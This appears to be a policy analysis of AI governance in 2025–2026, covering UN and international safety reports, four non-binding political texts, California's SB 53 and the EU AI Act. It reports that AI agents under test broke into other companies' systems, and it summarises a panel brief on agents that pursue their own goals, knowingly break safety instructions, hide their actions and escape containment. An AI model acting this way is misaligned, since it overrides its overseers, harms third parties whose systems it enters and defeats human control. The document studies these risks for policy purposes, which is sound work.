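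The AI panel also faced an early conflict between speed and care. The climate panel takes six to seven years over a full assessment, while the AI panel's 40 members had less than five months from their appointment. They met their deadline but had little time for outside review. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The members will have nearly a year to prepare it, so errors will be harder to excuse.

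### Do two assessments strengthen the shared picture?

The case for having both bodies is strongest where they cover different subjects. A health minister in Kigali and an official who tests frontier models in London need different reports, and a single report written for both would serve neither well. A second body also protects against the loss of the first, which still depends on Britain for part of its secretariat.

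Two reports that cover the same subject can confuse people when their figures differ. Bengio's team reported that the best models solved about 10% of the FrontierMath problems around the start of 2025, while the UN panel gives 19% for January 2025. Both figures may be correct if they come from different versions of the test or different ways of running it, but a delegate who compares them will not know that. A government that dislikes a finding could also quote whichever report words it more weakly.

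In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) worries more that scientific efforts on AI safety are isolated from each other than that they contradict each other. She heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and helped lead the Geneva session on safe AI. She writes that efforts such as the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and a forthcoming report on AI safety from the Global South have mostly proceeded separately. She wants the Dialogue to connect them, and she wants the government institutes that test AI models to help the panel decide what to measure and how.

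A sensible start would be for the two projects to share one dated set of capability figures and explain any difference in their conclusions. Their separate reports would then be more useful than confusing. Bengio is in a position to arrange this, but it would not make their findings on frontier risk fully independent or bring the United States back to either report.

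## Autumn 2026: new commitments after security incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had also got into other companies' systems. By the end of November, leaders and companies had issued four political texts on the safety of frontier AI, a subject that governments had almost entirely avoided at the New Delhi summit in February.

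### A scientific brief in two months

The UN Scientific Panel published a brief on the Hugging Face incident on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. OpenAI had disclosed the incident in July, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The panel therefore took about two months, less time than the two main reviews of an IPCC report alone take.

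Because the panel worked this quickly, the brief was less polished and probably had less outside review. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version", and the press release prints one sentence of a member's statement twice. The panel had no access to company records, so it relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the obvious lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel worries more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Bengio said researchers had long expected people to lose control of an AI system if three things coincided: its goal conflicts with what people want, it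 is capable enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. He added that in this incident they coincided "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The brief distinguishes this problem from ordinary mistakes. Errors caused by a lack of knowledge usually become less frequent as a system improves. But if a system pursues a goal that conflicts with what its users want, better planning makes it more effective at achieving that goal. Governments therefore cannot count on more capable models to solve the problem, and safeguards that work today may fail against agents that understand and plan around them.

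The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommending policies, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. This is closer to its mandate than the July report, where it wrote that legal incentives "are needed". The UN's own news service missed this distinction in an article that Global Issues published as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

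Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, argues that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks, according to CNA. The panel also blames poor security, but it doubts that better security will be enough for more capable agents. One incident in a badly secured environment cannot settle the question, though similar behaviour in a well-secured one would be much harder to explain as an engineering failure.

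### Four texts in nine weeks

None of the four texts is legally binding.

| Text | Who agreed | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Leaders of 20 states and the European Commission | Calls for mandatory testing before release, shared incident reports and a possible international institution |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |
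| Paris Call for AI safety and security, 9 November | Nine states and nine companies at first | A common evaluation framework, published results, incident alerts and shutdown mechanisms |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, 23 November | The summit's hosts, with no published list of other supporters | More investment in AI capacity in poorer countries |

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control on the day the panel published its brief. Leaders from Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa were among the first to sign. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks more of others than of its signatories. The signatories call on companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but none of them promises to pass the law needed to make testing mandatory.

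They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 had hoped to have proposals for such thresholds by February 2025, but the leaders still did not name any in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, so most of the companies the institution would have to inspect were outside the signatories' jurisdiction.

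The White House accord came eight days later and asks nothing of governments. Its six companies promise four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It also makes sure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
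2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks the same things from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories write that it "may make sense" to turn the accord's steps into law later.

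All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, so the accord matters only where it differs from them. Its outside auditor and board committee are firmer commitments than anything in the Seoul text, where companies promised only to take advice from trusted outsiders. But the accord's four layers omit Seoul's risk thresholds and its promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. They also do not require anyone to publish an audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories set no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

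On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Hinton, wrote in an open letter that voluntary commitments were not enough. They wanted an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, and they wanted developers to keep new frontier models off outside networks at first. Two days earlier, according to CNA, the Trump administration had lifted a block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. Lifting the block drew less attention than the accord, but it may do more for independent testing because the institute already has staff who can test such models.

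### What the signatories of the Paris Call promise

President Macron hosted about fifty people on 9 November, some by video. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bengio and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The meeting continued the talks that leaders and AI companies held at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as its first signatories, including Hugging Face and the company whose agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The states were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

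The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want it to focus on misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and on risks from autonomy and misalignment, "including loss of control". They plan to build on existing frameworks and on the network of government institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit.

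In strong wording on independent evaluation, all signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, with evaluation by competent third parties. But if a country has neither set nor recognised any standards, a company there has nothing to comply with. The passage on developers' own duties is weaker. Developers promise to support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways "consistent with existing practices", so a company that admits few outsiders now could continue as before.

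The promise to publish is clearer. Signatories agree to release the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. A ministry without its own laboratory could then compare models from different companies, which is hard when each developer chooses its own tests and how to present the results. The signatories don't say who decides which findings are sensitive.

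On incident alerts, the signatories commit to sharing information and building early warning systems. But on the practical questions, they only "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline for a company to tell anyone after it discovers a break-in by its own agents. Governments commit more firmly to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees.

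Developers also commit to disclosing what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks are known. They must be able to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so a safeguard that applied only after release would have come too late. For open models, developers only acknowledge the danger that users will remove the safeguards, and they want to preserve the benefits of publishing such models.

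The signatories cite neither the International AI Safety Report nor anything by the UN Scientific Panel. They list political groundwork rather than scientific findings: the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul company commitments, the Evian meeting, a Security Council meeting on 23 September and the Call for Control. Bengio attended in Paris, and his organisation LawZero supports the text, so the organisers can hardly have wanted to keep scientists out.

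### How the 2026 text differs from the 2025 Statement

France had hosted both meetings, less than two years apart, but the two texts have little in common.

| Subject | Paris Statement, February 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | Nine states and nine companies |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | A risk to evaluate and manage |
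| Cyberattacks and weapons | Not mentioned | A particular focus |
| Duties of developers | None, but a reference to earlier voluntary commitments | Disclosure of known risks, shutdown mechanisms |
| Jobs and energy | Observatories on both | Not mentioned |
| Scientific assessment | Support for a future UN panel | None cited |

By November 2026 the UN panel existed and had published a brief on exactly the kind of failure that the Paris signatories were discussing.

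China and India had signed in 2025 but were not among the first signatories in 2026. The United States sent a cabinet member but did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google and Meta did not sign either, although both had signed Trump's accord. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both texts at the start.

Britain refused to sign the 2025 Statement, which it called too weak on governance and national security. It signed the 2026 text, which deals with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, without the United States. This makes its stated reason for refusing in 2025 look more credible than it did after New Delhi, when Britain accepted a vague text alongside the Americans. But refusing to sign in 2026 would also have been awkward for a government that runs one of the leading institutes for testing AI.

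Support for the Paris Call grew quickly, though the counts differ slightly. On 10 November, Stanciuc listed six countries and ten companies. Stanciuc's list left out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but included the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch list. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) lists 17 states and ten developers by 20 November. Three days later, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The 18 may represent fewer than 18 countries, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed the Call for Control.

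The same article reports that 32 states and the European Commission have signed the Call for Control, up from 20 states two months earlier. The Call is easier to sign because it requires less of its signatories.

### "Lacks teeth"

The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA) objected that the Paris Call is too weak and sets no shared limits on risk. In September 2025, CeSIA had helped coordinate the Global Call for AI Red Lines (Fast Company, 2025), which asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026 (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025).

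The criticism is accurate. The signatories speak of the "urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results", but they set no date for the evaluation framework, the repository or the alert system, and nobody faces a penalty for breaking a promise. Mistral AI, one of the Paris signatories, had already missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework without penalty.

The French presidency presents the Paris Call, which remains open to new signatories, as the first text to gather company commitments behind a coordinated international response. The claim to be first needs qualifying, because companies and governments had already backed a joint plan for safety testing at Bletchley Park. Macron came closer to answering the objection in a video message on 23 November, when he argued that access to markets should depend on agreement to the principles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks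 On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

Losing access to a large market would be a serious penalty. But governments would have to write the condition into law, and a company could agree to the principles without following them. The United States would probably object, because two of its largest developers have not signed and Vice President Vance warned foreign governments in 2025 against tightening rules on American companies. The EU may not see the need, since its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

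### Bridgetown: safety for countries that buy AI

The UN and Barbados hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had said beforehand that the proposed framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation". Countries could use it to build up their own safety institutions. The organisers planned no negotiated text.

In the Call to Action, the summit urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also supported an international effort to keep frontier AI under human control and proposed that countries in a region share pools of AI chips. The Berliner Zeitung reports that the declaration contains no firm funding. António Guterres hopes for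 about three billion dollars in initial pledges to a global fund, but the declaration names no donors.

Capacity and safety are more closely linked here than they were in New Delhi. According to World Bank figures that Gill cited, high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A country without such a team can do little if an AI agent developed abroad breaks into a local bank.

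Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted more than help. When asked, she said that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency. She would make the cut-off "a condition of the sale". Like Macron, she wants to use her country's bargaining power as a buyer, but Barbados has far less of it than the EU, so small states would have to make such demands together.

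### Incidents, executives or reports?

The incidents are the simplest explanation for the new interest in safety, and both the texts and the timing support it. The leaders who signed the Call for Control refer to AI systems that have recently circumvented safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". The companies in Washington promised that their models would not hack other systems, a promise missing from the Seoul commitments. The signatories in Paris extended shutdown mechanisms to training and internal use. Canada, Germany and Kenya signed the Call for Control in September, after endorsing the New Delhi declaration in February, which did not contain the word "safety" or "risk".

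France was already bringing governments and AI companies together before OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July. Macron's November meeting followed up the talks at Evian in June. The incident may have made the text stricter or persuaded more people to sign it, but only a comparison of drafts from before and after July could show this.

The best direct evidence of influence on governments is for company leaders' warnings, because a head of government gave them as his reason for acting. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Stubb had launched their initiative in response to concerns from representatives of AI companies. The Call also mentions warnings from "leading scientists and executives". In Bridgetown, Guterres said that developers were sounding the alarm themselves and that "we have a responsibility to take those warnings seriously".

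Officials may cite whichever reason is most persuasive, and a warning from the people who sell the product is unusually persuasive. The executives' warnings are also hard to separate from the incidents, which happened at their companies. The executives also have a stake in the rules, though that doesn't make their warnings wrong. The Paris signatories want clear liability rules partly to give AI companies "legal certainty", which large developers with lawyers and testing teams can use better than small ones.

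Scientists had described such failures in some detail before they happened. At the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026, Bengio named autonomous agents that can reach the internet, use credentials and interact with one another as a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). On 1 July, the UN Scientific Panel warned that science could not guarantee that agents would follow instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating, as Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) reported. OpenAI disclosed the break-in later that month.

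These forecasts were good, but governments did little about them at the time. The New Delhi declaration was ready before Bengio spoke, and the Geneva Dialogue in July ended without commitments. The panel's September brief is also very unlikely to have prompted the Call for Control, because the two came out on the same day and leaders in 20 countries had already agreed to sign. The Trump administration had rejected the panel in February, so it is unlikely to have based its accord on the panel's findings. The brief could have influenced the Paris Call seven weeks later, but the signatories did not cite it, and the terms they used, "misalignment" and "loss of control", were common long before either report existed.

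The reports may still have affected how governments understood the incidents. A minister who had never heard of misaligned agents could have accepted LeCun's view and asked only for better network security. The Paris signatories asked for this too, but they also named misalignment as a risk in itself. Years of scientific assessments probably made this interpretation easier to accept, although executives were also spreading it.

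The incidents therefore best explain why governments acted in the autumn, and the executives' warnings helped persuade at least some of them. The reports probably influenced how governments understood the problem, but there is no good evidence that a particular finding led to a particular promise. This is disappointing for authors who foresaw the danger, and it also suggests that a report can be useful long after publication, once an event makes officials look for an explanation.

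### Tests in 2027

The panel's findings, including those on agents, will go to the UN's second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*. Switzerland will then host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June. In August, before any of the four autumn texts existed, Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reported that the government had settled the summit's broad outline. Switzerland will have to decide whether to build on those texts or choose its own themes, as France and India did.

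Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The group includes the United States and China, neither of which was among the first signatories of the Call for Control or the Paris Call. A G20 text on reporting incidents would cover most of the leading developers' home countries, even if its wording were weaker.

Guterres has set the most ambitious deadline. In Bridgetown he asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade them. The Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to the plan.

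The Paris signatories set themselves no deadline, but their promise to publish test results is easy to check. When delegates arrive in Geneva, anyone will be able to see whether the public repository exists and which companies have put their results in it.

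## California and the European Union: from report to binding rules

California and the European Union have both involved scientists in making enforceable rules for frontier AI. In California, a group of experts wrote a report, and the legislature copied parts of it into a law. In the EU, experts drafted guidance that companies can use to comply with the AI Act, and a scientific panel now advises the officials who enforce the Act.

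### From a veto to a law

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. According to a press release from the California Senate, he then asked a group of experts for "workable guardrails" and a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

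The group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published the final version on 17 June. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) offer eight principles that follow an approach they call "trust but verify", and they argue neither for nor against any particular bill. They leave out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental effects of data centres.

Wiener already had another AI bill, SB 53, before the legislature. He amended it in July to include the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic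 Risk* (2025), calls it the first law of its kind in the United States and describes SB 1047 as a stricter version.

### What California took from the international report

Bommasani and his co-authors "build directly upon" the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report rather than survey the science from scratch. They take from it their account of what models can and can't do and the division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They quote its passage on the evidence dilemma at length and use it to argue for policies that produce more evidence. Like the report, they separate harms that researchers have clearly established, such as scams and privacy violations, from risks for which the evidence is unclear but growing.

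The California group then added developments since the international report's cut-off in December 2024. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks.

Some of the content of Bengio's international report then reached the law. In the findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), legislators express concern about catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Bommasani and colleagues list the same three risks in almost the same words and attribute the list to Bengio's report. The legislators do not mention that report, and they leave out its systemic risks, such as disruption of the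 labour market.

Bommasani helped to write both reports and Bengio reviewed the California draft, so the agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. The second report mainly brought the first one's findings to a government that had asked its own experts for advice.

The California report seems to have influenced the law. Legislators state in the law's findings that the group "has recommended sound principles", and they repeat several of those principles nearly word for word. An analysis for a committee of the California Assembly says the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on frontier AI, and he signed this one after his experts reported.

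But the bill had also changed. The same analysis calls SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047 and its approach "very light-touch", so Newsom may have signed it mainly because it required less of companies. Wiener had also wanted a law before the expert group existed. The report therefore probably influenced what kind of law California passed more than whether it passed one. Even so, the evidence that a scientific report affected a government's actions is clearer here than for any AI summit.

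### Three principles and their clauses

The table compares three subjects in the report with the matching duties in SB 53.

| Subject | What the report recommends | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Companies should publish information about their systems, and others should be able to verify it | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model |
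| Whistleblowers | Protection for people who disclose problems | Developers may not punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law |
| Incidents | A system for reporting harm after release | Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury |

SB 53's transparency rules require much the same kind of safety framework that companies promised in Seoul, and they explicitly cover models a developer uses internally. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the law allows penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including a failure to follow its own framework.

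These duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model with over 10^26 operations. One penalty at the maximum would cost the smallest of these companies 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue. As in Seoul, each company writes its own thresholds, and vague thresholds give the attorney general little to enforce.

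SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a danger outside her own work must rely on California's older, general whistleblower law. The new protections are fairly strong for the employees they cover. Once an employee has shown that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates on any investigation.

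SB 53's rule on reporting incidents is narrower than the principle behind it. Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to learn from the harms that appear once people use a model widely. The law's definition of a critical incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic damage, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An AI agent might break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. If nobody is hurt and the damage is below a billion dollars, the developer has to report the break-in only if the agent also deceived the developer in this way.

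### What the law left out

One of the report's principles is that "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" are key instruments for increasing transparency. Legislators included this sentence in the law's findings but removed "third-party evaluations". The law likewise does not require large developers to hire outside evaluators, though developers must describe their approach to using them and disclose how far evaluators were involved in testing a new model.

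Bommasani and colleagues had also recommended a safe harbour, or legal protection, for outside researchers who test a company's models, but SB 53 does not include one. The law also does not require developers to get the state's approval before releasing a model. The public will learn little about individual incidents, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year.

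The report's advice on thresholds had more success. The group called thresholds imperfect but necessary and wanted governments to be able to change what they measure as well as their values. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must review recent evidence every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's scheduled assessments, except that California's legislators would have to pass any change themselves.

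They may need to do so soon, because the threshold of 10^26 operations counts training and later fine-tuning but not the computation a model uses to produce each answer.

### How much evidence should come first?

SB 53 deals mostly with the risks for which the evidence was weaker when the experts wrote their report. Should California have waited?

Opponents of early regulation tend to say that governments should wait for evidence before making rules. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz titled an article "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst". A rule imposes costs from the day it takes effect, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never happen. Officials who don't know how a danger would arise may also require the wrong safeguard. Opponents can also point to the cost for small firms, as JD Vance did in Paris, and to how quickly technical change outdates rules.

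*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating favours inaction, because companies hold the data. For example, a legislator might want proof that a model can help a novice make a weapon before she votes for any rule. If the developer has run the relevant tests but publishes only a summary, she might find it inconclusive and vote against a bill that would have required the company to disclose the tests. The evidence would then stay inconclusive, and she would have the same reason to vote no the next year.

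Bommasani and colleagues describe something similar in the history of tobacco, where companies suppressed independent research and weakened American states' attempts to protect consumers. They also cite oil companies' internal documents on climate change. They avoid claiming that AI companies have the same motives, and note that many have called for transparency and published safety frameworks.

A third position is that early rules should aim to produce evidence. Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including all three leaders of the California group, wrote about science- and evidence-based AI policy in the journal *Science* in 2025. The California report applies the idea by recommending public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reporting. People who disagree about the danger can still support such rules, because if the risks are small, a few years of incident reports should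 help sceptics show that.

This approach has two weaknesses. Even with better evidence, legislators will have to decide how much risk justifies limiting a model, and they may disagree about that as much as before. The approach also assumes that smaller incidents will give warning of larger ones. If the first serious incident is a catastrophe, a report filed within 24 hours will come too late to prevent it.

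The California group also wants governments to accept more kinds of evidence, including simulations, historical comparisons and theoretical predictions. It argues that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. The analogy is weaker than it sounds because physicists can calculate a bomb's effects from well-tested theory, while the group itself says that AI's scientific foundations are immature and that experts disagree about how likely the worst risks are. Predictions about loss of control deserve attention, but less confidence than predictions from nuclear physics.

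How much evidence a rule needs depends on what it would do. A ban or a licensing system can do a lot of damage if it is mistaken, so it is reasonable to ask for strong evidence first. The argument for waiting is weak for a disclosure requirement, because the requirement would produce some of the evidence its opponents ask for. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, but it lets companies choose which tests to run and whether outsiders may repeat them, so it only partly solves the problem that Casper and his co-authors describe.

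### Experts draft Europe's Code of Practice

The EU passed its AI Act before the first full International AI Safety Report was published, and left much of the technical detail for later. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models from attackers. Its rules for general-purpose AI have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Code of Practice explains how a company can comply.

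The European Commission appointed independent experts as chairs to lead the drafting of the Code's chapter on safety and security. They worked on it for nine months, according to their statement on a site run by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit co-founded by Max Tegmark. Separate groups dealt with assessing risks, reducing them by technical means and managing them within a company. The chairs published drafts in rounds and revised them after outside comments, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final version came out on 10 July 2025.

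Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists Daniel Privitera, a co-author of the first full International AI Safety Report, as one of his vice-chairs. Anka Reuel, a vice-chair of the governance group, was in the writing group of the California report. The clearest link between the international report and the Code is the people who worked on both. They very likely brought the report's ideas with them, but showing that any particular measure in the Code came from the report would take matching passages like the ones in SB 53.

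Companies may choose whether to sign the Code, but a developer that refuses must still satisfy the AI Act in some other way. Developers that refused the Seoul commitments had no equivalent obligation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

Companies and campaigners could also lobby during each of the several rounds of comments. Comparing the drafts could show which measures became weaker, but not who was responsible. People who wanted regulation lobbied too. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, were the source of SB 53.

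### A panel that can raise the alarm

The AI Act also created a scientific panel, separate from the UN body with a similar name. It has up to 60 independent experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least one comes from each EU country, and at least 80% come from the EU and closely associated countries such as Norway. Members may not have conflicts of interest with AI providers, and each must publish a declaration of interests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Governments did not require this of the UN panel.

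The panel's most important power is the "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Article 90* page and the Future of Life Institute's overview describe how it works:

1. The panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU, or that it belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.
2. A simple majority of the members approves the alert.
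3. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, with the relevant facts, its reasons and a contact at the company.
4. The Commission informs a board of national representatives. It may then demand documents, test the model and request changes.

Article 90 lets the Commission act on an alert but does not require it to act or to explain why it has not. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to request information from a company, but the AI Office can refuse. The panel does publish its opinions and recommendations, so ignoring a majority of its scientists could embarrass the Commission.

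The panel also started late. According to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, the Commission planned in July 2025 to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until its full enforcement powers began in August 2026. But it had begun looking for members only in June 2025, and it announced their appointment on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026), so the panel had no members for ten of the twelve months its alerts were supposed to cover.

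Other parts of the AI Act are late as well. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it did so because technical standards were missing and member states were slow to set up national authorities. The rules for general-purpose models stayed in force, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that provide these models.

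### What these channels have that a summit lacks

| | AI summit | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can bind companies | Nobody | The legislature | EU lawmakers, with the Commission as enforcer |
| Who receives the evidence | Whoever the host invites | Office of Emergency Services, Department of Technology | The Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | None for acting on a report | 15 days for most critical incidents, a yearly review of the evidence | A date in each request for information |
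| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines |
| Scientists' role afterwards | A new report for a later summit | Academics can comment on the yearly review | A permanent panel that can send alerts |

A summit host can ignore a scientific report without explaining why, as France and India did. Newsom could not do this as easily, because the legislature sent him a bill based on principles from experts he had chosen himself, and he had a few weeks to sign or veto it. He could have refused again, but only by publicly rejecting a particular bill.

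Requiring someone to respond probably matters as much as having the power to make binding rules. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send, and the Department of Technology must report to the legislature each year, even when nobody there is interested in AI. The EU specifies who receives its scientists' warnings but leaves the response to the Commission's discretion, so on this point its system is weaker than the 60 experts and formal alerts might suggest.

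New legislation could also change both sets of rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could undo much of it. EU lawmakers have already amended the AI Act once, though so far they have left its rules for general-purpose AI largely unchanged.

### The first enforcement test

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. On 29 August 2026 it sent developers legally binding requests about their security, use of outside evaluators and monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Companies can be fined for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of a model.

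After the break-ins by AI agents, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, called a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October. The panel then contributed questions to a second set of requests, which the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. The requests covered every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The scientists thus helped write questions that the companies were legally required to answer, whereas the UN panel could only present its findings in Geneva in July.

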